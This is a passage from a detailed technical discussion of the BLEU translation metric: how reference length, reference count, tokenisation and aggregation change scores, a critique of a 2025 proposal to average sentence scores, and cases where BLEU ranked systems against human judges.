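Each convention has a drawback. Suppose the references have 12 and 17 tokens. Under the closest-length rule, a 15-token output is compared with the 17-token reference and counts as too short, but deleting one token brings it closer to the 12-token reference and removes the penalty. The average-length rule can penalise an exact copy of a human translation. The shortest-length rule has neither problem, but it tolerates short output, and adding references can make it more lenient.

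The jump in the closest-length rule also affects pooled scores. In a test set of 100 such segments, 15-token outputs total 1,500 tokens against an effective reference length of 1,700, so the penalty is again 0.875. If the system drops one token from only 50 of the outputs, both totals become 1,450 and the penalty no longer applies. A system tuned for BLEU could learn to drop words like this, although it might also lose n-gram matches.

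### The number of references

Post (2018) pointed out in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* that these conventions seldom matter in practice, since most test sets have one reference. The number of references matters far more. The 2017 WMT competition supplied two references for translation from English to Finnish. The same output from one system, online-B, scored 22.04 against one of them and 25.25 against both, a rise of 15 per cent.

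NIST's Arabic and Chinese test sets had four references, and systems scored in the high 40s on them, later in the low 50s. Post thought these scores had given people the impression that some language pairs score very high, because papers often leave out the number of references.

### Tokenisation

BLEU compares tokens, so the score depends on how a program splits the text. The program must split the output and the reference in the same way. Even then, changing the tokeniser can change the n-gram counts and therefore the score.

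Researchers often call a score "tokenised" or "detokenised" BLEU. These names are misleading, because a scoring program always works on tokens. The difference is whether the researcher splits the reference into tokens before scoring, which Post calls user-supplied tokenisation, or leaves this to the scoring program, which Post calls metric-supplied tokenisation.

To measure the effect, Post processed online-B's output and the references for 12 translation directions at WMT 2017 in several ways. Three of the directions show the pattern.

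| processing | English to Russian | English to Finnish | German to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moses, a common tokeniser | 33.3 | 22.2 | 31.2 |
| Moses, with hyphenated compounds split | 33.3 | 22.6 | 31.7 |
| Moses, with rare words masked | 33.8 | 25.4 | 31.4 |
| WMT's own tokeniser | 32.0 | 22.0 | 33.0 |
| WMT's own tokeniser, ignoring capitals | 32.8 | 22.4 | 34.2 |

Excluding the masked version, the choice of tokenisation changed the score by 0.5 to 1.8 points across the 12 translation directions, and by about 1.0 on average. A fixed adjustment cannot correct for this, because WMT's tokeniser gave a higher score than Moses for German to English and a lower one for Russian. Ignoring capital letters usually raised the score by about another half a point to a point.

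The masked version imitates a mistake that Post thought researchers could easily make. Older neural systems had a limited vocabulary and replaced every rare word with one placeholder. If a researcher does the same to the reference, any rare word in the output matches any rare word in the reference. Masking raised the Finnish score by 3.2 points. Post admitted making a similar error in an early version of his own workflow, where processing the reference shifted scores by half a point.

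Marie and colleagues found larger differences on two of the best entries at WMT 2020. Volctrans's Chinese-to-English output scored 36.6 BLEU with standard settings, 38.2 in lower case, and 39.5 after they standardised the punctuation and split the text aggressively. The four highest-scoring systems in that competition were within 0.3 points of each other. On chrF, a metric that compares runs of characters instead of words, the same output varied only from 0.653 to 0.664.

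Finer splitting tends to raise the score because small pieces match more easily. The guide *Computing and reporting BLEU scores* gives an example from a university course in which text split into parts of words scored highest. In the same example, scoring already tokenised text with the scoring program's own tokeniser turned off added about 3 points.

*Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example of how tokenisation alone can change a sentence's score. Glosses are written labels for signs, such as "HAMBURG1*". The system's output has seven glosses and the reference has ten. Four of the seven glosses and one of the six bigrams match, giving a smoothed score of 10.18. SacreBLEU's default tokeniser, which is designed for ordinary text, separates each asterisk from its gloss. The output then has 11 tokens, of which seven match, three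 of them asterisks. The asterisks also link neighbouring glosses into longer matches, including two 4-grams, and the score rises to 25.61. The researchers recommend turning tokenisation off for glosses.

### SacreBLEU and its version string

Post's solution was to keep researchers from handling the references themselves. Researchers who build parsers, programs that analyse grammar, had compared scores safely for decades because they all used the same scoring code and settings file. Translation researchers had several scripts, most of which relied on the user to prepare the text.

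He therefore wrote SacreBLEU, which downloads the standard test sets and their references, takes the system's output as ordinary text, and applies WMT's tokeniser to both the output and the references. Its scores match WMT's official ones. With each score it prints a signature, a line of abbreviated settings that researchers can paste into a paper.

The entries in Post's example show that version 1.2.10 of the program scored the WMT 2014 test set for English and German against one reference (#.1). Scoring was case-sensitive (c.mixed), with exponential smoothing and WMT's standard tokeniser, 13a.

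The WMT 2014 test set for English to German exists in two versions. After finding problems during the evaluation, the organisers removed about a tenth of the sentences, which left 2,737. They later released a corrected set of 3,004. Many researchers didn't know there were two versions and gave only the test set's name, which doesn't identify which one they used. SacreBLEU has a separate label for each version.

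SacreBLEU only helps if researchers use it and report the line of settings it prints. Marie and colleagues found papers that compared SacreBLEU scores with scores from other tools, and papers that left out the line.

### Languages without spaces, and languages with many word forms

WMT's tokeniser splits text mainly at spaces and punctuation. Japanese and Chinese do not put spaces between words, so an unsplit sentence could become one long token that either matches completely or not at all.

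The remedy is to split the text into words or characters first, but the score depends on which. Suppose a sentence has 24 characters, forming 12 two-character words, and only the eleventh character is wrong. With characters, the precisions for n-grams of length 1 to 4 are 23/24, 21/23, 19/22 and 17/21, and the score is 0.884. With words, they are 11/12, 9/11, 7/10 and 5/9, and the score is 0.735.

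Even two tools that split text into words may disagree about where a word ends. SacreBLEU uses MeCab to split Japanese text. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) instead used KyTea on both output and reference before running SacreBLEU, and recommends that others do the same on its benchmark. Its Japanese scores are comparable with one another but not with scores based on MeCab.

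*Computing and reporting BLEU scores* argues that a shared tokeniser matters more for comparability than a linguistically accurate one, and that better word splitting doesn't necessarily bring BLEU closer to human judgement. For languages that no standard tool can split into words, it recommends chrF, which doesn't require word splitting.

BLEU matches whole words exactly, so a wrong ending counts as much as a completely wrong word. This is a particular problem for languages with many word forms. Finnish expresses "in my house" as one word, *talossani*, and "in the house" as *talossa*. A system that confuses the two gets two of three words right in English and none in Finnish.

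This may partly explain why, in Post's data, online-B scored lower when translating from English than into English for all six languages: Czech, German, Finnish, Latvian, Russian and Turkish. With WMT's tokeniser, it averaged 23.1 from English and 28.8 into English. The system may also have translated into English better, but we cannot tell from the scores how much of the gap comes from that and how much from word forms.

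### Comparing languages and test sets

A system that scores 35 into French and 25 into Finnish is not necessarily better at French, because the tokens differ in size, the references differ in wording, and the test texts may differ in difficulty and segment length.

The last two problems remain when the target language stays the same. As the section on tuning described, one Arabic-to-English system scored 47.9 on newswire and 16.3 on weblogs. The system was the same both times, but its weblog translations may well have been worse.

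Averaging over languages doesn't remove the problem. For translation out of English, *Doc2FRC* reports the average d-BLEU score across target languages. This average can compare two systems tested on the same languages, but languages with high scores influence it more. A 10 per cent improvement adds 4 points to a score of 40 and only 1.5 points to a score of 15.

Koehn (2011) wrote, "Nobody knows what a BLEU score of 30% means". He listed the number of references, the language pair, the subject matter and the tokenisation among the factors that determine the score. He also reported experiments in which one human translation was scored against others. The human scores were barely higher than machine scores, if at all, although the human translations were better.

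### Tables that label scores as good or bad

Several publishers nevertheless offer a general scale for interpreting BLEU scores. In the conference tutorial *Evaluating the Output of Machine Translation Systems*, Lavie (2010) wrote that scores over 30 generally reflect understandable translations and scores over 50 reflect good and fluent ones. On the preceding slide, Lavie cautioned that scores are not fully comparable across languages, or even across test sets for one language.

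Google Cloud's *Evaluating models*, a help page for customers who train their own translation systems, has a more detailed table. The right-hand column below adds scores from this report that fall into each range.

| BLEU | Google's label | a score in this range |
|---|---|---|
| under 10 | almost useless | 9.3: IBM's best commercial system in 2001, two references |
| 10–19 | hard to get the gist | 19.3: IBM's human translator H1; 10.2: the sign language sentence, no tokeniser |
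| 20–29 | gist clear, significant grammatical errors | 25.7: IBM's human translator H2; 25.6: the same sign language sentence, default tokeniser; 28.1: G-Transformer on TED talks, by sentence |
| 30–40 | understandable to good | 30.0: the same G-Transformer output, by document; 34.7: H2 again, with four references |
| 40–50 | high quality | 47.9: the Arabic system on newswire, which scored 16.3 on weblogs |
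| 50–60 | very high quality, adequate and fluent | 52.5: System B in the two-segment test set |
| over 60 | often better than human | 65.8 or 72.0: the 30-token output with every tenth word wrong |

The translation by H2, a native speaker of English, would be labelled ungrammatical or good in the table, depending on the number of references. One unchanged output moves up a range when the scorer switches from sentences to documents, and another when the scorer turns on a tokeniser. The top label is the least defensible, since a text with an error in every tenth word can hardly be better than a professional's.

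Google's worked example has the same problem. The candidate "The Opportunity rover is combating a big sandstorm on Mars" scores 0 against a reference about a NASA rover battling a dust storm because it has no matching 4-gram.

*Evaluating models* warns that comparing scores across languages and test sets is "strongly discouraged", but the single table directly below covers every language and test set, which encourages readers to make that comparison. Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric* has the same table without the warning.

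Nguyen, Pham and Quan (2026) reproduce both the warning and the table in *Leveraging Sentence-oriented Augmentation and Transformer-Based Architecture for Vietnamese-Bahnaric Translation*. They translate into Bahnar, a minority language of Vietnam, and test on 1,988 sentence pairs from news, textbooks and folktales. Google gives no evidence for the ranges in any language, and Bahnar's word forms and spelling differ from those of the languages most researchers test. The scores can still show which of the group's own systems did better on those sentences.

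### Scores copied from other papers

Researchers comparing a new system with an older one can save work by copying the older system's score from its paper instead of running the system again. Marie and colleagues found that this was rare before 2015, but that nearly 40 per cent of papers did it in 2019 and 2020. Not all of these papers used SacreBLEU.

Readers often can't check whether the copied scores are comparable. Post could not determine the scoring method with certainty in four of seven influential translation papers, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. The problem extends beyond translation. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) examined 110 papers on computer-written text, found automatic metrics in 98 of them, and reported that a high percentage gave no implementation details.

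A copied score also rules out the significance tests described earlier, because paired resampling needs both systems' translations and a copied score comes without them. Marie and colleagues found that 38 papers from 2019 and 2020, or 17.4 per cent, relied on BLEU alone, compared it with copied scores, used neither SacreBLEU nor a significance test, and compared systems built on different data.

### What two scores must share

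Two BLEU scores are comparable if the following are identical:

- the test set, in the same version and with the same division into segments;
- the references and, if there are several, the rule for their effective length;
- the tokenisation, and the treatment of capitals and punctuation;
- the maximum n-gram length and the smoothing.

SacreBLEU's line covers most of this list, but it does not always record how the text was divided into segments. The line that *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* gives for version 2.0.0 contains the number of references, the treatment of capitals, the effective-order setting, the tokeniser, the smoothing and the version. Two research groups could divide the same documents differently and get identical lines. Publishing the translations avoids this, since anyone can then score both systems in the same way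 and test the difference.

Comparable scores show only which output matches the references better. To credit a new method with the difference, researchers also need to train both systems on the same data. Marie and colleagues trained the same English-to-German system several times, changing only the maximum length of the training sentences. It scored 30.9 with a limit of 120 subword units and 26.6 with a limit of 60. They noted that papers rarely mention this setting.

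## The 2025 proposal to average sentence scores

At the 2025 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Paulo Cavalin, Pedro Domingues and Claudio Pinhanez urged machine translation researchers to "stop using corpus-level aggregation", the pooling of counts that defines corpus BLEU, and to average sentence scores instead. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* reports that mean sentence BLEU agrees with human judges far better than corpus BLEU does. If they are right, most BLEU scores since 2002 are poor evidence of translation quality. But WMT's figures for the competition they analyzed contradict this result, which probably comes from an error in the calculation rather than a flaw in corpus BLEU.

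The proposal matters most for languages that neural metrics don't cover, because researchers will depend on BLEU and chrF there for some time. Cavalin and colleagues say neural metrics cover about a hundred languages, while almost 7,000 lack enough data even to train a translation system.

### The experiment

Cavalin and colleagues used data from the 2023 WMT metrics task, which tests automatic metrics against human ratings. They grouped 468,850 translated segments in 147 language pairs into 492 system outputs, each containing one system's translations of one test set. The average output has 953 segments.

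Most of the 492 probably didn't come from competing translation systems. The data include challenge sets, which pair correct translations with deliberately incorrect ones to test whether a metric can tell them apart. One of these sets, ACES, covers 146 translation directions (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2023, *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task*). With two outputs for each direction, ACES would account for 292 of the 492.

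For each output, Cavalin and colleagues calculated three scores with SacreBLEU's default settings:

- corpus BLEU;
- mean sentence BLEU;
- a bootstrap mean, for which they drew 1,000 segments at random with replacement, calculated corpus BLEU on them, repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results.

They considered the bootstrap mean the most statistically reliable of the three and judged the other two against it. They also calculated all three versions of chrF.

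They then compared the scores with human ratings. They used MQM ratings for three language pairs. For eight, they used direct assessment, in which raters score translations from 0 to 100. Within each language pair, they calculated the correlation between the systems' metric scores and human scores. The table gives the average over language pairs.

| score | correlation with MQM | correlation with direct assessment |
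|---|---|---|
| corpus BLEU | 0.425 | −0.006 |
| bootstrap mean of BLEU | 0.762 | 0.456 |
| mean sentence BLEU | 0.776 | 0.729 |
| corpus chrF | 0.392 | 0.285 |
| bootstrap mean of chrF | 0.804 | 0.793 |
| mean sentence chrF | 0.806 | 0.802 |

Averaging sentence scores brought chrF within 0.05 of BERTScore, a neural metric. The researchers attributed the gap between averaged sentence scores and corpus scores to the extra weight that corpus scores give to long sentences.

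They also cut each test set down to 1, 10 or 100 random segments, repeating this 1,000 times. With more segments, mean sentence BLEU followed the bootstrap mean much more closely, but corpus BLEU hardly improved. They concluded that scoring a whole test set with corpus BLEU is similar to scoring a single segment.

Their survey of papers from 2020 to 2023 is useful whether or not this conclusion holds. Of the 341 papers that reported BLEU, only 10 stated how they combined the sentences. Six used corpus BLEU, three a bootstrap mean and one the mean of sentence scores. Another 210 mentioned a scoring program that pools by default, usually SacreBLEU, so about 216 papers probably used corpus BLEU. The other 121 don't give enough information to tell.

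### A bootstrap mean that doesn't match

The average of many bootstrapped corpus scores should be almost the same as the original corpus score. Each resample has 1,000 segments from the same test set, so its pooled precisions differ only slightly from the originals, and the differences largely cancel out. In an example in SacreBLEU's documentation, the corpus score is 22.675 and the mean of 1,000 bootstrap scores is 22.669. In another example, with five systems, the two figures never differ by more than 0.1 points. The concavity of the geometric mean pulls the bootstrap average down a little, as it did with IBM's 20 blocks.

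Cavalin and colleagues found a large difference in the opposite direction. Over the 492 outputs, corpus BLEU averaged 0.29 and the bootstrap mean averaged 0.43. Their correlation was only 0.53. The bootstrap mean correlated much more strongly with mean sentence BLEU, at 0.95, and the corresponding correlation for chrF was 0.99.

The weight BLEU gives long sentences can't explain the gap between corpus BLEU and the bootstrap mean. Each bootstrap score is itself a corpus score, so that weighting affects both numbers in much the same way. The same function should have produced both from the same translations, so at least one of them is probably not what the paper describes.

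The finding about single segments is also hard to believe. In Koehn's experiments, 300 sentences spread across a large collection scored within about two points of the whole collection, while a single sentence can score anywhere from 0 to 100.

### The same competition in WMT's report

Freitag and colleagues, who organised the 2023 metrics task, published correlations for the same three MQM language pairs and for eight pairs with direct assessment. Like Cavalin's group, they calculated BLEU with SacreBLEU's corpus function and default settings, but they averaged sentence scores for chrF. The table compares the two groups' results for the metrics both used. The WMT figures are averages over the language pairs in the report.

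| metric | MQM, Freitag and colleagues | MQM, Cavalin and colleagues | direct assessment, Freitag and colleagues | direct assessment, Cavalin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference | 0.923 | 0.923 | 0.923 | 0.926 |
| BLEURT, a neural metric | 0.936 | 0.872 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| BERTScore | 0.865 | 0.855 | 0.823 | 0.821 |
| chrF, mean of sentence scores | 0.817 | 0.806 | 0.807 | 0.802 |
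| corpus BLEU | 0.807 | 0.425 | 0.764 | −0.006 |

For the other four metrics, the two groups agree to within 0.011 in seven of eight comparisons, so they almost certainly used the same ratings and nearly the same systems. For corpus BLEU, they differ by 0.38 and 0.77. The lowest correlation between BLEU and direct assessment for any language direction in the WMT report is 0.519, for English to Czech.

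The tokeniser doesn't explain the difference either. Cavalin and colleagues used SacreBLEU's default tokeniser for every language, although it is unsuitable for Japanese. In an example in SacreBLEU's documentation, a Japanese output scores 2.1 with the default tokeniser and 14.5 with the Japanese one. But Freitag and colleagues list the same default tokeniser, and their corpus BLEU still had correlations of 0.833 for English to Japanese and 0.804 for English to Chinese.

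The advantage of averaging disappears when the WMT figures for corpus BLEU are used. In those figures, corpus BLEU has correlations of 0.807 and 0.764 with the two kinds of human rating, while the mean sentence BLEU of Cavalin's group has correlations of 0.776 and 0.729. These gaps are too small to show that pooling is better, since small differences in the data or software could account for them.

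The WMT report also includes an averaged version of BLEU that splits text into parts of words. It had higher correlations than corpus BLEU, 0.832 with MQM and 0.815 with direct assessment. However, it changes the tokeniser as well as the aggregation, so some of the improvement may come from the tokeniser. The largest gains included Japanese and Chinese, where the default tokeniser does worst.

### Both calculations at WMT 2020

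Mathur, Wei and colleagues had already made a cleaner comparison in *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020). They scored 208 systems in 18 translation directions with both corpus BLEU and mean sentence BLEU, using the same SacreBLEU settings for each. They noted that the sentence scores were not intended to be averaged. The table shows correlations with direct assessment.

| | corpus BLEU | mean sentence BLEU |
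|---|---|---|
| average over 17 directions | 0.880 | 0.885 |
| average over 13 directions, without outlier systems | 0.723 | 0.743 |
| Inuktitut to English | 0.569 | 0.649 |
| Russian to English | 0.884 | 0.916 |
| Polish to English | 0.549 | 0.502 |

The averages leave out English to Inuktitut, where correlations were low for both scores (0.163 for corpus BLEU and 0.129 for the mean on the full test set). In the other 17 directions, mean sentence BLEU had the higher correlation in ten, corpus BLEU in five, and they tied in two. The largest difference was 0.080, for Inuktitut to English.

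The second row of the table leaves out systems whose human scores were far from the median. Such outliers can make any metric look good, as the gap between machines and people did in IBM's experiment. Without them, the average advantage of mean sentence BLEU grows from 0.005 to 0.020. This is some evidence for averaging, but the correlations in each direction are computed from only a few systems, and the gain is far smaller than the one Cavalin's group reported.

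### Did the program score only the first segment?

Incorrectly formatted references could explain much of the 2025 result. SacreBLEU takes a list of reference sets, each with a translation of every segment. The TorchMetrics and Hugging Face functions for computing SacreBLEU instead take a separate list of references for each segment.

Suppose a test set has 953 segments with one reference each. SacreBLEU expects the references as one list of 953 sentences. If a researcher instead supplies 953 lists of one sentence each, the input represents 953 references for a single segment. If the program then pairs translations with references until the references run out, it scores only the first translation.

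The TorchMetrics documentation illustrates the two formats with three short translations. Their correct corpus BLEU against the first set of references is 0.451. The first translation is identical to its reference, so a program that stopped after scoring it would return 1.

This mistake would produce several of the odd results:

- Corpus BLEU would not become more reliable with more segments, because it would always depend on one.
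- Each bootstrap score would also depend on one segment, but a different random one each time. The average of 1,000 such scores would be close to mean sentence BLEU, which fits the correlation of 0.95.
- A single sentence tells us little about a system, so a correlation near zero with human ratings would be unsurprising.
- The first translation could match words in any of the 953 references. This would raise its score and could explain why the bootstrap mean (0.43) was higher than mean sentence BLEU (0.39).

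The fall in correlation as test sets grow also fits roughly. Let ρ be the share of the variation in sentence scores that comes from differences between system outputs, and treat the rest as independent noise. The correlation between one sentence's score and the mean over N sentences, including that one, is then

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With ρ = 0.35, this gives a correlation of 1 for one segment, 0.64 for ten and 0.60 for 100. For the same numbers of segments, Cavalin and colleagues found correlations between corpus and mean sentence scores of nearly 1, about 0.7 and about 0.6.

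Other results fit less well. If first segments were typical, corpus BLEU would average about 0.43, as the scores of random segments do, instead of 0.29. To get 0.29, first segments would have to be unusually hard to match, perhaps because many are headlines. The extra references also don't seem to have raised chrF, whose bootstrap mean averaged 0.57, compared with 0.58 for the mean of sentence scores.

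The mistake is therefore only a possible explanation, and confirming it would require the researchers' code. In the January 2025 version of the paper, they promise to release the aggregated data, but the footnote has a placeholder where the link should be. There seems to be no published reply or replication. The researchers acknowledged that they relied on one dataset and one scoring program, though they considered both adequate. Running a second program, such as NLTK, might have exposed a formatting error.

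### The case for averaging

There are good reasons to average sentence scores even without the 2025 result. Every segment counts equally, so a few good long translations can't outweigh many bad short ones. Averaging also limits the effect of any one segment. In a test set of 1,000 segments, no single segment can change the mean by more than 0.1 points on the 0 to 100 scale, whereas a single sentence of repeated tokens lowered a corpus BLEU score by almost seven points in Marie and colleagues' test.

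A mean also has an ordinary standard deviation, so researchers can compare two systems with a paired t-test, as Freitag and colleagues did with MQM scores. Cavalin and colleagues recommended averaging partly because bootstrapping takes more computation. The difference is small if a program stores each segment's match counts and lengths, since each resample then only requires adding them up. The t-test also doesn't solve the problem that neighbouring sentences are not independent. A stronger reason to average is that improving one segment always raises the mean but doesn't always raise corpus BLEU.

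Averaging also resembles how WMT scores systems with human raters. In direct assessment, raters rate each segment from 0 to 100, and a system's score is the average of these ratings, so a long segment counts no more than a short one.

The resemblance is weaker for MQM. Freitag and colleagues gave most major errors a weight of 5 and most minor errors a weight of 1, added up the weights in each segment and averaged the sums over the test set. Because all systems translate the same segments, this average ranks them exactly as the total error weight would. A long segment has room for more errors, so it can affect the result more.

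If a translation is perfect except for its fifth word, its sentence BLEU is 0.66 when it has ten words and 0.93 when it has 40. If the error is major, it adds 5 to the MQM total in both cases. In this respect, MQM is closer to corpus BLEU, which counts errors across the whole text, than to mean sentence BLEU.

Human rankings also depend on the unit used for averaging. *In the Blind* (2026) compares averages over segments with averages over documents in a recent evaluation. Machine translations corrected by people ranked eighth by segment and second by document, while human translations from scratch ranked first both ways. A metric that agrees better with one of these rankings isn't necessarily better at judging translations.

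### The case for pooling

Mean sentence BLEU depends on how zero counts are smoothed and, for very short segments, on the effective-order option, but these settings hardly affect corpus BLEU. This is why NLTK and SacreBLEU, with default settings, gave the two ten-token segments discussed earlier the same corpus BLEU but different means.

Researchers would have to report these settings and the aggregation method, which few do now. SacreBLEU's signature records the smoothing but has no entry for aggregation, so one paper could report a corpus score and another an average of sentence scores under the same signature.

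Corpus BLEU also gives longer translations more weight. This suits a contract, where a paragraph usually matters more than its heading, but a reader of film subtitles may care about each line equally. Chen and Cherry's average, weighted by reference length, also gives longer sentences more weight and keeps a score for every sentence, but it still needs smoothing.

An unweighted mean also depends on how the text is divided into segments. In the two-segment test set, System A led System B by 0.618 to 0.440 on mean sentence BLEU because its perfect ten-token segment had half the weight. If an evaluator splits the 40-token segment into four equal parts, and each part scores the same as the whole did, the means become 0.388 for A and 0.517 for B, so B leads with the same output. Corpus BLEU puts B ahead before the split, and would still do so afterwards unless the new boundaries changed the match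 counts a great deal.

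## Systems that BLEU ranked against human judgement

In NIST's 2005 evaluation of translation systems, the Arabic-to-English entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) uses this case and an experiment of its own to argue that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation.

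### One entry out of seven

Two English speakers rated each sentence from 1 to 5, first for fluency and then, after seeing a reference translation, for adequacy. They did not consult the Arabic source. Callison-Burch and colleagues compared the average ratings of seven entries with their BLEU scores and calculated R², the square of the correlation coefficient. R² is the share of the variation in the ratings that a straight-line relationship with BLEU explains.

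| | all seven entries | without the entry the judges ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| adequacy | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| fluency | 0.002 | 0.742 |

The other six entries were phrase-based statistical systems, which build a translation from short phrases learned from translated text. All six were trained on the same collection, and most were tuned for BLEU with MERT. The seventh entry was only partly automatic. English speakers who knew no Arabic chose among machine translations of each phrase and then edited the result. The researchers knew this entry well because Callison-Burch had written its description for NIST.

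The correlation between BLEU and human judgement reached 0.99 in IBM's experiment, partly because of the gap between machines and people. In the 2005 comparison, one entry with human help lowered it almost to zero. Both figures are unstable because there were so few data points, but the 2005 result shows that BLEU's agreement with judges can depend on which systems are compared.

One news sentence shows how the entry that the judges preferred lost BLEU points. It reported that Kharazi, an Iranian official, would boycott a conference because Jordan's king had accused Iran of meddling in Iraq. The preferred entry translated the boycott as "will not attend the conference", and the judges gave it 5 and 4 on each scale. The system that came second by BLEU left out the boycott and produced "Kharazi's statements to the conference because of the Jordanian King", which got 3 and 2 on each scale.

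| | tokens | unigram matches | bigram matches | trigram matches | 4-gram matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| preferred by the judges | 31 | 24 | 19 | 15 | 12 |
| second by BLEU | 30 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 10 |

The token counts treat the possessive ending and the full stop as separate tokens. The geometric means of the precisions are 0.574 for the good translation and 0.592 for the bad one. The good translation has "will not attend" where a reference has "would boycott", and "interfering" where it has "meddling". BLEU gives credit for a synonym only if a reference contains it.

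### Systran and two statistical systems

People had helped with the 2005 entry, so it could not show whether BLEU also misjudges fully automatic systems. Callison-Burch and colleagues tested this with Systran, a commercial rule-based system, on French-to-English text from the European Parliament. They trained one statistical system on the full collection of 14 to 15 million words per language, and several more on parts of it. They then picked one trained on 1/64 of the text, about 230,000 words per language, because its BLEU score on 2,000 test sentences was slightly higher than Systran's.

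BLEU ranked Systran last of the three systems. Three judges rated each system's translations of 300 sentences, and they rated Systran far higher than you would expect from its BLEU score. One likely reason is that both statistical systems had learned the Parliament's usual phrasing from its proceedings, which were also the source of the references. Systran's rules were not learned from those proceedings, so it would more often choose a correct phrase that the reference lacked.

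The same problem may have affected the WMT competitions. BLEU's correlation with human judgement was low for English and German in most years from 2006 to 2012. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, suggest that strong rule-based systems with low BLEU scores may have been the cause. By 2016 BLEU had barely changed, but few rule-based systems still took part and judges mostly preferred statistical systems.

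### Reordering a sentence without changing its score

BLEU doesn't check where an n-gram appears in the sentence, so it constrains word order only weakly. Callison-Burch and colleagues worked out how weakly, using a translation from the same 2005 evaluation about a prisoner's transfer to Miami. It reads "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane ..." Cutting it wherever two neighbouring tokens don't form a matching bigram leaves three single tokens ("when", "taken" and the first comma) and five longer pieces, such as "he was" and "to the American plane".

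The sentence has 18 tokens and therefore 17 pairs of neighbours. Ten of these pairs match a reference and seven don't, so there are seven cuts and eight pieces. Every matching n-gram of two or more words lies inside one piece, because all of its bigrams match too. Changing the order of the pieces therefore can't break a match. Eight pieces can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 ways, and in general a sentence with k tokens and b matching bigrams has

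(k − b)!

arrangements that score at least as high as the original. For example, "which will taken, to Miami, Florida. he was when appeared calm to the American plane" has the same 15 unigram, 10 bigram, 5 trigram and 3 4-gram matches. One of the references also has 18 tokens, so there is no brevity penalty, and both versions score (15/18 × 10/17 × 5/16 × 3/15)^(1/4) = 0.418. Some other arrangements score higher because they happen to create a new match at a join.

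The number of arrangements falls quickly as a translation improves. If every bigram matches, k − b is 1 and only the original order remains. But some sentences from the system that BLEU ranked second in 2005 had more than 10^73 arrangements, which requires at least 55 pieces.

A translation's words can also change without changing its score. The tokens "when" and "taken" match nothing, so a system could replace them with "black" and "helicopters" and score the same. The researchers also combined 15 words from different references, including "would take", "carry him" and "seemed quite", into a string with the same number of matches at every n-gram length. "Take" and "carry" translate the same source word, but a candidate can match both because BLEU doesn't record which reference a match came from.

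No real system shuffles its phrases at random, and Callison-Burch and colleagues acknowledged that their variants were artificial. Their argument shows that two translations of very different quality can have identical scores. They used the 2005 entry and Systran as evidence that this sometimes matters when people compare systems.

### Words that count equally

BLEU also gives a name or a verb no more weight than an article. Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, measured the consequences on 5,000 photographs, each with five English captions written by people. They scored one caption per photograph against the other four, as if it were a system's output, and got a BLEU of about 20.

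They then replaced every "a" in the captions with a placeholder, which changed 16.7 per cent of the tokens and reduced the score from 19.95 to 9.20. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen content words reduced it only to 13.63, although readers would lose far more of the meaning. Articles affect the score so much because they are common and so appear in many matching n-grams. Replacing every "woman" with "man" lowered the score by only about 0.3 points, so a translation system that always got people's sex wrong could score almost as high as one that got it right.

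Output made of frequent phrases can also get a high score, even if it ignores the input. The same researchers searched the training data for the sentence that gave the highest BLEU when used as the output for every item in the test set.

| test set | repeated sentence | its BLEU | BLEU of a strong system |
|---|---|---|---|
| video captions | "A man is playing" | 30.6 | 47.9 |
| photograph captions | "A pizza is sitting on top of a table" | 9.1 | 34.4 |
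| everyday dialogue | "Where do you want to go?" | 3.8 | 6.2 |

The video result depends on the references, because each video had up to 41 captions. "A man is playing" has only one 4-gram, and it matches if any of those captions contains the phrase, as "a man is playing a guitar" does. Many outputs also look alike in captioning and dialogue tasks. A translation test set with one reference per sentence would give a repeated sentence far fewer chances to match, so the result doesn't mean a translation system could reach 30 this way.

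Caglayan and colleagues found that BLEU scored Google Translate higher than the human translations in NIST's 2008 Chinese-to-English test set. The four human translations averaged 38.2 when each was scored against the other three. Google Translate averaged 41.8, also against three references at a time. The researchers therefore advised against using BLEU to claim that a system translates as well as people do.

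### A high score and a poor rating

In the NIST and Systran cases, good translations got low BLEU scores. Tan, Dehdari and van Genabith (2015) describe the reverse, a poor translation with a high score, in *An Awkward Disparity between BLEU / RIBES Scores and Human Judgements*. Their entry in the 2015 Workshop on Asian Translation, which translated patents from Korean to Japanese, scored 85.23, 16 points higher than the organisers' baseline of 69.22.

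The organisers showed crowd workers the entry's translations beside the baseline's and asked which was better. Five people judged each item, and the majority decided whether the entry won, lost or tied. The human score was

100 × (wins − losses) / (wins + losses + ties)

The entry scored −17.75, so it lost much more often than it won. Tan's group had also submitted a copy of the baseline, which should have scored about zero but got +3.50. Random variation of that size can't explain −17.75.

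One sentence shows part of the reason. The entry and the baseline differed mainly in how they spelled the Japanese word *sorezore* ("each"). The entry used the same spelling as the reference, one found in patents, and scored 64.03. The baseline used the everyday spelling and scored 43.29, but the judges preferred it. The judges were not patent experts, so the entry's higher score may be defensible, but a 20-point gap is too large for one spelling.

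In another sentence, the entry made a serious error by giving a material's crystallisation temperature as its melting temperature. All five judges preferred the baseline. BLEU also scored the baseline higher, but only by 58.8 to 53.3. The BLEU gap for a harmless spelling was almost four times the gap for this factual error, so a system can gain more from matching patent conventions than it loses from its mistakes.

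### Proper and improper uses

Callison-Burch and colleagues did not want researchers to abandon BLEU, because it is cheap and allows work that would otherwise be impossible. They considered it suitable for:

- tracking broad, incremental changes to one system;
- comparing systems with similar methods, such as two phrase-based statistical systems;
- tuning a system's parameters, until someone proposes a better metric.

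They considered it unsuitable for:

- comparing systems with radically different methods, especially when only some of them work with n-grams;
- detecting improvements in aspects of translation that BLEU measures badly;
- monitoring improvements that affect only a small part of a test set.

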